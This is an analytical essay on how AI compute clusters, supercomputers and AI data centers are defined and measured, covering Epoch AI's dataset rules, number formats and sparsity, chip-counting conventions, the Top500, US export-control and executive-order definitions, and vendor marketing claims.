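Epoch AI creates a new entry in its cluster dataset if an upgrade raises performance by more than 20 percent or replaces most of the chips. At Colossus 1, this rule would give three entries for the same building:

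| Chips | H100-equivalents | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | — |
| 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 100% |
| The same, plus 30,000 B200s | About 276,000 | 38% |

The last upgrade added only 15 percent more chips, so a 20 percent rule based on the number of chips would not have produced a third entry.

Adding up the three entries would give 576,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the site has, so Epoch AI links each entry to the one it "builds upon" or is "superseded by". In their analysis of ownership and location, Pilz and colleagues drop the older entry once the newer one is operational. A cluster counts as operational when at least 80 percent of it can run a workload. Epoch AI normally dates this from the first confirmation, which often comes a few months late, so totals can lag behind construction.

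The 20 percent rule can treat identical additions differently. Suppose a campus opens eight equally powerful buildings one at a time. If each addition is compared with the campus just before it, the second through fifth buildings create new entries, since even the fifth adds 25 percent. The sixth adds exactly 20 percent, and the seventh and eighth add less, so none of them creates an entry. If the comparison is with the last entry, which had five buildings, the seventh creates a new entry because the campus is then 40 percent larger. Epoch AI's documentation doesn't specify which comparison to use.

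Replacing chips raises a similar question. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so replacing 14 percent of a cluster's H100s with B200s would raise its performance by 21 percent and make it a new cluster, although the other 86 percent of its chips would be the same. A change of owner or user has no effect under this rule, so Colossus 1 remained the same cluster when Anthropic took over its capacity.

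Epoch AI has since stopped recommending the cluster dataset and directs readers to its data center directory, which tracks changes differently. Each site has one permanent record with a series of dated snapshots, 576 in all for the 96 sites. Abilene, for example, is still listed as the same data center after growing from about 255,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to about 1,019,000 in the latest figures. The directory also lists the owner and user of each group of chips on a given date, where Epoch AI knows them.

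This avoids deciding when a cluster becomes a new one, but it identifies a cluster by its site. If a company moved 50,000 chips from one campus to another, the first campus's record would shrink and the second's would grow, and the directory has no dedicated field for recording that the chips were the same.

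## Computing performance: which operations and which chips are counted

Legal thresholds and rankings for AI clusters mostly use computing performance, measured in operations per second. Analysts usually calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. But a data sheet lists several speeds for the same chip. Depending on which speed is used, the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in the US definitions of a large cluster is equivalent to between about 25,000 and 101,000 H100s. The chip count can also vary, because Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU.

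### Number formats and sparsity

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16, so shorter formats are less exact. Pilz and colleagues compare using a shorter format to writing "$15 billion" instead of "$15,228,349,053.84". Shorter numbers need less memory and are easier to multiply, so chips process them faster. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

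AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8-bit. Epoch AI now believes most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, and that inference is more likely to use a 4-bit format. Developers rarely publish this information, so outsiders usually can't tell which format a particular cluster uses.

Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. To calculate 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 6, for example, the chip can leave out the two middle products and still get 12, with two multiplications instead of four. The data sheet counts all four, which doubles the advertised speed. Nvidia's chips can normally skip multiplications this way only if two of every four parameters are zero, which isn't the case in most AI work.

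Nvidia's H100 product page lists speeds of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet, these speeds include sparsity and are half as high without it. So 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it.

Halving a chip's speed with sparsity no longer gives its speed without sparsity for every chip. Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, has a 4-bit speed of 50 quadrillion (50 × 10¹⁵) operations per second with sparsity and 35 quadrillion without, according to Nvidia's specifications. Halving the first figure would give 25 quadrillion, which is 29 percent too low.

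Sparsity can also distort comparisons between chip generations. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin, at 50 quadrillion operations per second, is five times as fast as Blackwell, the previous generation. But Nvidia's figures for Blackwell work out to 20 quadrillion per GPU with sparsity and 10 quadrillion without, so the claim evidently compares Rubin with sparsity to Blackwell without it. When both are measured with sparsity, Rubin is 2.5 times as fast.

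### How many chips make 10²⁰ operations per second

Dividing 10²⁰ by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips that reach the threshold:

| Convention | H100s needed | Rubin GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | Not listed |
| 4-bit, without sparsity | Not supported | 2,900 |
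| 4-bit, with sparsity | Not supported | 2,000 |

The H100 figures differ by a factor of four and the Rubin figures by more than twelve. Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would need about 63 MW if the rule counts 16-bit operations, but 7 MW if it counts 4-bit operations without sparsity.

Besides excluding sparsity, the 2024 Commerce proposal specified in a note in the Federal Register text that a multiply-and-add (D = A × B + C) counts as two operations, as is standard in the industry. Counting it as one would have doubled every number in the table.

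However, the proposal gave integer and floating-point operations as examples without specifying the number of bits for either. A company with 75,000 H100s would have had 0.74 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1.48 × 10²⁰ on 8-bit numbers, so it could have used the 16-bit figure to argue that it had nothing to report.

The proposal's wording, a "theoretical maximum" for "AI training", arguably means the speed of the fastest format in which a chip can train models. That would have put the threshold at about 50,500 H100s. For Rubin, it would be about 2,900 GPUs, because Nvidia advertises a 4-bit speed for training. If the wording instead refers to the format developers normally use, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold would fall each time developers adopted a format with fewer bits, even if the rule stayed the same.

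US export controls on chips partly adjust for the length of the numbers a chip processes. They multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number to get its "total processing performance". *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data center services company Introl, gives 15,832 for Nvidia's H200, which is its 16-bit speed of 989.5 multiplied by 16. Multiplying its 8-bit speed of 1,979 by 8 gives the same result. But Nvidia's Rubin scores 140,000 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and 64,000 with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster threshold in these units would still have to specify which result counts.

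### Theoretical peak and measured speed

Data sheets give a chip's theoretical peak, which is its speed if it never has to wait for data. Measured speed is the number of operations a real program completes divided by the time it takes. For example, a training run that would take 11.6 days at the theoretical peak would take 29 days if the cluster averaged 40 percent of that speed.

The gap between theoretical and actual performance depends on the network and software as well as the chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite a higher theoretical speed, and they expect similar problems with Chinese chips that lack mature software. Two clusters with the same theoretical peak may therefore train a model at very different speeds.

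Even so, the theoretical peak is the more practical measure for a legal threshold. Anyone with a chip count and a data sheet can calculate it, even for an unfinished cluster. Measuring actual speed requires access to the machine, and the result depends on the program, so an owner who wanted a low result could use inefficient software.

### H100-equivalents and rankings

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are based on theoretical 8-bit speeds without sparsity, so each one stands for 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

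The choice of number format made little difference for Blackwell GPUs, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. It matters much more for Rubin GPUs, which each count as 4.0 H100s with 16-bit numbers and 8.8 with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which equal about 111,000 H100s using 16-bit speeds and 243,000 using 8-bit speeds. There is no direct conversion for 4-bit numbers because the H100 has no 4-bit speed to divide by.

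Comparing datasets that use different number formats can overstate growth. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus 1 at 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers when it had 200,000 chips, and Epoch AI now puts it at 5.46 × 10²⁰ on 8-bit numbers. The second figure is 2.7 times the first, but the site grew by only 38 percent in H100-equivalents.

Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds because 8-bit speeds would have overstated the practical performance of some machines from the early 2020s, which supported 8-bit numbers before developers widely used them to train models. They acknowledge that this choice leaves out the gains companies later made by switching to 8-bit training.

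Rankings also depend on whether they use power or computing performance. Epoch AI's late 2026 figures for four of the largest sites show the difference:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
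| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle ranks first by IT power, but Colossus 2 ranks first by computing performance, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle while SpaceXAI mainly uses Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Abilene leads in neither but has the highest performance per megawatt.

The order of the top sites is uncertain on both measures. New Carlisle's IT power is only 10 percent above that of Colossus 2, well within the margin of error of Epoch AI's power estimates. For most sites, Epoch AI doesn't know the exact hardware. It infers the type of chip from what the company probably had at the time, then calculates the number of chips from the site's power, so any error in the power estimate carries over to the performance estimate.

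### What counts as one chip

Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that consists of one CPU and two Blackwell GPUs. Each of these GPUs is a package, a single component that contains two dies (pieces of silicon). The GB200 NVL72, a full rack, therefore has three possible chip counts, even without its CPUs:

| Unit | Number in one GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|
| Superchips | 36 |
| GPU packages | 72 |
| GPU dies | 144 |

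An announcement of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 superchips, which contain 100,000 GPUs and equal about 253,000 H100s. It could also mean 50,000 GPUs, which equal half as many H100s. Epoch AI considers the second reading more likely. The same confusion can lead someone to multiply a number of GPUs by the data-sheet speed of a superchip, which doubles the result.

Nvidia has twice changed how it counts GPUs. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's annual conference that it had been wrong to call a Blackwell package one GPU and that each die would now count as one, according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia therefore named its next rack Vera Rubin NVL144, although it had 72 packages. In January 2026 the company went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. An Nvidia director told reporters that this was consistent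 with how the company had described Blackwell.

The unit also affects sales figures. At the 2025 conference, Huang reported that the four largest US cloud providers had bought 1.3 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2024. They had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages in 2025. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) also gives this figure as 3.6 million dies. A Hopper GPU has only one die, so purchases had grown 1.4-fold in packages and 2.8-fold in dies. In 8-bit computing performance, they had grown about 3.5-fold.

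Some product names now refer to different amounts of hardware than they did in 2025. In March 2025, Data Center Dynamics described the planned Rubin Ultra NVL576 as a single rack with four dies in each package. A year later, The Decoder described a system of the same name as eight racks with 72 GPUs each. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, list a single rack with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs as NVL144. Nvidia had previously used that name for the smaller Rubin rack, then dropped it.

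| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages in one rack | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one rack |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages in eight racks |

Old documents don't always show which count they used. Nvidia replaced "NVL144" with "NVL72" in a blog post about an October 2025 industry meeting, and only an editor's note mentions the change. A rule or dataset that counts chips therefore needs to specify whether it counts packages or dies, and to record the exact model instead of relying on the number in the model's name.

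### Memory speed and inference

Operations per second are a poor guide to a chip's inference performance because the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating. Patel and colleagues divide inference into two phases. In the first, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, and computing speed is the main limit. In the second, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the main limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory.

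A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. A model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce each token, the chip must read every parameter and perform about two operations with it.

| Limit on one H100 | Calculation | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB | 48 |
| Computing speed | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 140 billion operations | 14,000 |

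With a single user, the chip would use less than 1 percent of its theoretical computing speed. Providers increase this share by serving many users at once, so that each time the chip reads the model's parameters, it can use them for every user.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for sale in China. It has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but high memory bandwidth, and Pilz and colleagues report that it performs about as well as the H100 on some inference work. DeepSeek probably owns roughly 30,000 H20s. They would count as only about 4,300 H100-equivalents by computing speed, but could match nearly 30,000 H100s on such inference work. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend assessing systems by operations per second for training and by memory bandwidth for inference.

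Computing speed and memory bandwidth also give different results for newer chips. One Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100s by 8-bit computing speed but only 5.7 by memory bandwidth. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, but its memory bandwidth is 43 percent higher than the H100's.

US export policy has started to use both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of certain chips to China case by case rather than refusing them by default. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by an AI policy institute, explains that higher bandwidth helps with training larger models and using chips more efficiently.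 The H200 is below both limits. A chip with the H20's modest computing speed would still not qualify if its memory bandwidth reached 6,500 gigabytes per second.

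## Supercomputer: scientific, legal and commercial uses

Researchers rank supercomputers by how fast they solve a set problem with 64-bit numbers. US export rules define them by theoretical speed within a limited volume, and companies often advertise theoretical speeds on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A company can therefore call its AI cluster the world's largest supercomputer even if the cluster has never appeared in the best-known ranking.

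### The Top500 and its test

The Top500 lists the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted a test result. It has come out every June and November since 1993. Its test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), requires the computer to solve a huge set of linear equations. A very small set is 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y is 3 and x is 1.

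HPL works in a similar way, but with millions of equations and as many unknowns. Solving n equations takes about ⅔ × n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time the machine needs. Solving 20 million equations takes 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 40 minutes at the current leader's speed. The test requires 64-bit accuracy because rounding errors can build up over so many steps.

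All the processors work on the same equations and keep exchanging results. A benchmark score, unlike a chip count, is therefore evidence that the machine has worked as a single system at least once.

The ten leading systems on the newest list, from November 2026, are the same as in June, according to TOP500 (2026). Only the first five exceed one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second:

| Rank | System | Location | HPL score |
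|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 exaflops |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 exaflops |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 exaflops |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 exaflops |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 exaflops |

LineShine has only CPUs and no GPUs. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 80 percent of its theoretical peak performance and drew about 42 MW. That power draw is an eighth of the IT power at Colossus 1.

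The ranking changes when machines can use shorter number formats. A related test, HPL-MxP, allows these formats for most of the calculation. El Capitan leads it with 16.7 exaflops, more than nine times its HPL score, while LineShine comes fourth with 7.92. TOP500 attributes LineShine's smaller gain to its lack of dedicated hardware for these formats.

A supercomputer's speed also depends on the type of problem. The HPCG test resembles scientific programs that spend much of their time moving data. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but with only 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), 1 percent of its HPL score.

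### Why most large AI clusters are missing

Entry to the Top500 is voluntary, and companies have little reason to enter their AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues note that the HPL test takes up engineers' time and machine time that a company could use to train or run models. Companies may also want to hide the number and size of their largest systems from competitors. Some publish promotional blog posts instead, which lets them choose what to reveal. Stokel-Walker (2026) calls running HPL a "distraction" for the owners of private clusters in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*.

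Some public institutions also do not submit results to the Top500. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, and notes that owners sometimes run HPL to check a new machine without submitting the result.

HPL is also a poor measure of performance on AI work, which mostly uses much shorter numbers than HPL's 64-bit ones. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100 chips, scores only 27 percent higher on HPL than Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. But Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers at almost seven times Fugaku's. Newer AI chips can do worse on HPL than older ones. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the later B300 can perform only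 a little over one trillion.

China's absence from the TOP500 list was partly political. Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid US sanctions. In late 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) described China as having several exascale-class systems but no longer taking part.

LineShine's entry in June 2026 partly ended that absence. China has 18 systems on the November list and the United States has 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 notes that no other large Chinese system was reported. These totals are a poor measure of how much computing power either country has.

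Eagle's result allows a rough estimate of where an AI cluster missing from the list would rank. Eagle's 8-bit speed implies that it has about 14,700 H100s, so its score of 561 petaflops is about 38 trillion 64-bit operations per second per chip. At that rate, the 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 would score about 7.7 exaflops. This is three and a half times LineShine's score and nearly 40 percent of the combined score of all 500 systems, which *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) puts at 19.57 exaflops. A much larger cluster would probably lose more time to communication and failures, but Colossus 1 would rank first even at half of Eagle's speed per chip.

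Small clusters are also missing from the November list. Its lowest-ranked system scored 2.857 petaflops, which about 75 H100s could match if each performed as well as those in Eagle. That many H100s would fill roughly ten servers, and many companies own more.

The Top500 list now also changes more slowly than the industry. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) noted that only 27 systems were new in November, the fewest ever, while AI data centers were absorbing new hardware. First place therefore means the highest score among the systems that owners have submitted. The Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) is suitably careful in calling the top five the only "publicly verified" exascale computers.

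### The definition in US export rules

The US government legally defined "supercomputer" to restrict exports. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. The definition does not regulate supercomputers in the United States.

The current text, in section 772.1 of the BIS regulations, defines a supercomputer as a computing "system" that meets both of these conditions:

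- Its theoretical maximum is at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers.
- It reaches that speed within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

According to a note, this volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor space at a rack height of 6.5 feet. That area would hold 400 racks side by side if each measured 4 by 4 feet, as in the note's example. The volume can include the empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

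An H100 cluster meets the definition easily. Each chip performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. That many would have cost around $47 million in 2025 and fill 24 racks in Colossus 1. The US definitions of a large computing cluster set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, which requires more than 30 times as many H100s if 8-bit operations are counted.

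The volume limit makes little difference to such a dense machine. An owner with 64 H100s per rack would have to give each rack about 280 square feet of floor space to stay below 100 petaflops in any 6,400 square feet.

The 32-bit alternative matters for chips with little 64-bit performance. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, performs about one trillion 64-bit operations per second but 44 trillion 32-bit ones. A cluster would need about 100,000 H20s to meet the 64-bit limit, but only about 4,500 to meet the 32-bit one. DeepSeek's estimated 30,000 H20s would be enough for six supercomputers under the legal definition, if the chips in each group were close together and formed a system.

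The definition does not make clear whether a cluster larger than the volume limit is one supercomputer or several. At the note's rack size, the racks for the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would take up about 162,000 cubic feet, nearly four times the limit. The site would still meet the definition because a small part of it is fast enough. The ambiguity hardly matters for a control on parts, since a chip for any section of the machine would be going into a supercomputer, but it would matter if a government used the same definition to count supercomputers.

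The definition has no minimum network speed. A second note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores. When a company asked what that meant, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that such cores are in the same location and have a high-speed connection, such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over the internet across long distances do not count as closely coupled. But the agency added that the note was only a general description and imposed no extra requirements.

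One company also warned that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a computer past the threshold after an exporter had checked it. BIS replied that it did not expect exporters to get statements from every computer user in China, and that it would keep naming organisations involved with supercomputers. Another company pointed out that the rule did not stop Chinese customers from renting computing on machines outside China. BIS shared this concern and was still considering how to respond.

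US export rules have measured computers in floating-point operations since before GPUs became common in AI. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure with "weighted teraflops", which counts 64-bit operations and adjusts for the type of processor.

Another US law, available on GovInfo, covers the Department of Energy's research computers and uses a relative threshold instead of a fixed number. It defines a "high-end computing system" as one whose performance "substantially exceeds" that of systems commonly available for advanced science and engineering. This definition stays current as technology improves, but two officials could easily disagree about what it covers. The same law defines exascale computing as near or above 10¹⁸ operations per second, without specifying a number format. About 500 H100s reach that speed on 8-bit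 numbers.

### Three company claims

Google, Oracle and xAI have all compared their AI clusters with supercomputers or called them supercomputers:

| | Google, April 2025 | Oracle, September 2024 | xAI, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "more than 24x the compute power" of El Capitan | "first zettascale" cloud computing cluster | "the world's biggest supercomputer" |
| Number format | 8-bit for Google, 64-bit for El Capitan | Evidently 4-bit with sparsity | None given |
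| System boundary | One pod of 9,216 chips | Up to 131,072 GPUs | The cluster at Colossus 1 |
| Status at the time | Announced, not yet on sale | Open for orders | Operating |

When Google announced Ironwood, a new generation of its TPU chip, it claimed a speed of 42.5 exaflops for a full pod, compared with 1.7 exaflops for El Capitan, then first on the Top500. The Ironwood figure is a theoretical peak on 8-bit numbers, while El Capitan's is a test result on 64-bit numbers.

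When both are compared in 8-bit format, El Capitan's theoretical speed is about twice the Ironwood pod's. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with a theoretical 8-bit speed of 1.96 × 10¹⁵ operations per second according to AMD's specifications, for a total of about 87 exaflops.

In Google's defence, 64-bit speed is almost irrelevant to its customers, who want to train and run AI models. The pod is also a well-defined machine, since one network joins all 9,216 chips. Google could have made the fair and still impressive claim that a pod has about half of El Capitan's 8-bit speed with only a fifth as many chips.

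Oracle advertised 2.4 zettaflops (2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second) for its largest cluster of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which has 131,072 GPUs. That is about 18 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, which is consistent with Nvidia's 4-bit speed with sparsity. The same cluster would reach about 0.65 zettaflops on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, too little to be called "zettascale", and about 5 exaflops on 64-bit numbers. A reader who took "zettascale" as the next step after the exascale machines on the Top500 would therefore overestimate the cluster's 64-bit speed by a factor of more than 400.

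The boundary was also loose, because Oracle described the most that a customer could order, not a machine it had built. Oracle's best defence is that it called the speed a peak and said "up to", and that 4-bit numbers are useful for inference. The term has since become more accurate. Epoch AI's late 2026 figure for Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, equals about 2 zettaflops on 8-bit numbers without sparsity. If one network joins the eight buildings, Oracle now has a zettascale cluster by a stricter standard than it used in 2024.

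In October 2025 Oracle announced a successor, Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 GPUs and 16 zettaflops. That is 20 petaflops per GPU, which again matches Nvidia's figure for 4-bit calculations with sparsity.

xAI's claim has a better basis, although the company gave no speed and no test result. When Colossus opened, Musk called it the most powerful AI training system in the world. xAI's web page later used the broader phrase "the world's biggest supercomputer". The narrower claim is easier to support, because Pilz and colleagues also found Colossus to be the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. The estimate from Eagle's score suggests that it would have led the Top500 too.

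However, nobody outside the companies could rule out a larger secret cluster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. "The largest known AI supercomputer" would have been more defensible.

Such claims also go out of date quickly, so they need a date as well as a number format. xAI first used the phrase "the world's biggest supercomputer" for Colossus 1, but by late 2026 Colossus 2 had about four times its computing performance.

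### UltraCluster, Supercluster and SuperPOD

Names like these look like technical categories, but they are brands. Only some of them refer to a defined configuration:

| Name | What the company sells | Defined configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX SuperPOD | A design made of repeated units. With H100s, a unit has 32 servers and 256 GPUs | Yes, but the number of units varies |
| Google Ironwood pod | Up to 9,216 TPUs on one chip-to-chip network | Yes, at full size |
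| Amazon EC2 UltraCluster | Thousands of AI chips for rent on a fast network | No |
| Oracle OCI Supercluster | AI chips for rent on a fast network | No, only a maximum for each type of chip |

An analyst can convert "four SuperPOD units with H100s" into 1,024 GPUs, and then into power or operations per second, but cannot do the same for "an UltraCluster" without knowing the type and number of chips. The boundary of an UltraCluster is also unclear, because Amazon places it in one "availability zone", which by the company's definition can consist of several data centers.

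Even a defined name can change meaning. Nvidia has sold SuperPODs with several generations of chips, and the size of a unit has changed over time. Google's paper on the first Gemini models also uses "SuperPod", but for a block of TPUs unrelated to Nvidia's product.

A system with "super" in its name isn't necessarily a supercomputer. One SuperPOD unit with 256 H100s could probably enter the Top500, but it has only about 17 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, so a buyer would need six units to reach the threshold in the export rules.

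### Is a rented stock of chips a supercomputer?

A cloud provider may have 100,000 chips on one network and rent them to hundreds of customers, none of whom ever uses more than a few thousand. Pilz and Heim's definition requires a unified system, so on a strict reading this provider has no supercomputer.

People who run scientific computers use an older distinction between capability systems, which handle problems too large for smaller machines, and capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs. 翁 cites the Top500's organisers as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories", and from capability systems to capacity systems.

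But having many users can't disqualify a machine as a supercomputer, because scientific supercomputers usually divide their processors among many users too. They are distinctive because they can also run one job on all or nearly all of their processors. LineShine, for example, has run 22 applications at the scale of the whole machine, according to 翁.

A supercomputer can also be rented out. Eagle is part of Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft ran it as a single system long enough to place seventh on the Top500. It would be odd if Eagle stopped being a supercomputer whenever Microsoft divided it among customers.

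The most workable test is probably whether the operator could run one demanding job across most of the chips without rebuilding the network. An HPL score or a large training run would be good evidence, and a detailed network design would be weaker. Oracle's 131,072 GPUs would not have passed in 2024, because that number was a maximum order size. A provider with several clusters would have to count each one separately, even if it sold them all under one name.

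The US export rules issued by BIS define a "system" as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". A provider could argue that servers for different customers perform different functions and so are not one system. However, the definition of a supercomputer refers to "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity", which suggests that what the machines could do together matters more than how they are used at a given time.

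Colossus 1 is a good argument for classifying machines by what they can do rather than by their current use. xAI used it for training, which is a single job for a very large number of chips, while Anthropic uses it for inference, in which each copy of a model usually needs only a small group of chips. If the label depended on current use, Colossus 1 might have stopped being a supercomputer in 2026 without losing any hardware, and it could become one again if Anthropic started a large training run.

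## AI compute cluster and AI data center: defined by chips, use or capability

A cluster or site can count as "AI" because of the chips it contains, the work it does or the models it could train. A site such as Colossus 2 counts under all three definitions, but the choice matters for scientific supercomputers, cloud sites with many kinds of customer, and AI clusters that newer ones have surpassed.

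### By chips

Engineers tend to start from the hardware. *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on diagnosing faults, defines an AI cluster as two or more servers with AI chips, set up for a single task. Two servers with eight GPUs each, set up for one task, are therefore an AI cluster. This definition suits people who repair clusters, but a policy aimed at the largest clusters needs a stricter one.

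Pilz and colleagues combined a chip test with a size threshold. They accepted any chip commonly used to train leading models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. A chip missing from their reference list of AI hardware had to have these features:

- It supports number formats common in AI training, such as 16-bit floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers.
- It has units dedicated to matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI models.
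- It has high memory bandwidth.
- Someone has used it to train a model in Epoch AI's dataset of notable models.

Read literally, a chip needs all four, so a new design could not qualify until someone had trained a notable model on it.

Chips are easier to document than use or capability because companies announce them and manufacturers publish their specifications. A definition based on chips also classifies a site the same way when its tenants change, as they did at Colossus 1.

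The main objection is that the same chips also do scientific work. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, was the leading "AI supercomputer" of 2019 by these criteria, but the US Department of Energy had built it for research in many scientific fields. In Pilz and colleagues' year-by-year table of leading systems, the first that belongs to a company is a Meta cluster in June 2024. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the large systems of 2017 and 2018 mainly served scientific research and may not be comparable to later ones.

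Commercial lists have the same problem. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, maps large "GPU clusters" in the United States and Europe. Its map includes the scientific supercomputer El Capitan alongside clusters that cloud companies rent out on demand.

The chip test also affects how much companies' share of AI supercomputer performance appears to have grown. Pilz and colleagues found that it rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Counting only machines used mainly for AI would probably exclude Summit and similar systems, so companies' share would start higher and rise less.

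### By use

Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 instead defined an "AI data center" by its use, as a data center "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI", regardless of the type of chip. Summit would probably not have qualified, but a site full of ordinary CPUs would have if it mostly ran AI models.

The definition in the July 2025 order on permits is also based on use but adds a minimum size. In the Federal Register text, a "Data Center Project" is a facility that needs more than 100 MW of "new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". It is unclear whether "AI" also applies to "simulation". If it doesn't, a large new supercomputer for weather forecasting could be a Data Center Project.

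The two orders can classify the same new site differently:

| New site | Executive Order 14141 | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MW, of which 90 MW is for AI | AI data center | Not a Data Center Project |
| 300 MW, of which 120 MW is for AI | Not an AI data center, if power is the measure | Data Center Project |

The definition in Executive Order 14141 depended on AI's share of the site, whereas the one in the July order depends on how much new electrical load is for AI. A 200 MW cryptocurrency mine that switches to AI without drawing more power adds no new load, so it is not a Data Center Project.

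The July order reserves its benefits, such as financial support and faster environmental reviews, for "Qualifying Projects". A project can qualify if it has at least $500 million in committed capital spending, adds more than 100 MW of load, protects national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. A Data Center Project must by definition add more than 100 MW of new load, so it appears to qualify automatically. The other criteria matter mainly for projects that build or manufacture components, such as power lines and chips.

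A definition by use fits the purpose of both orders, which was to help companies build sites for AI. Applicants for federal land or a permit have to explain what the site is for anyway. A definition by use also excludes scientific machines that contain chips suitable for AI but are used for other work.

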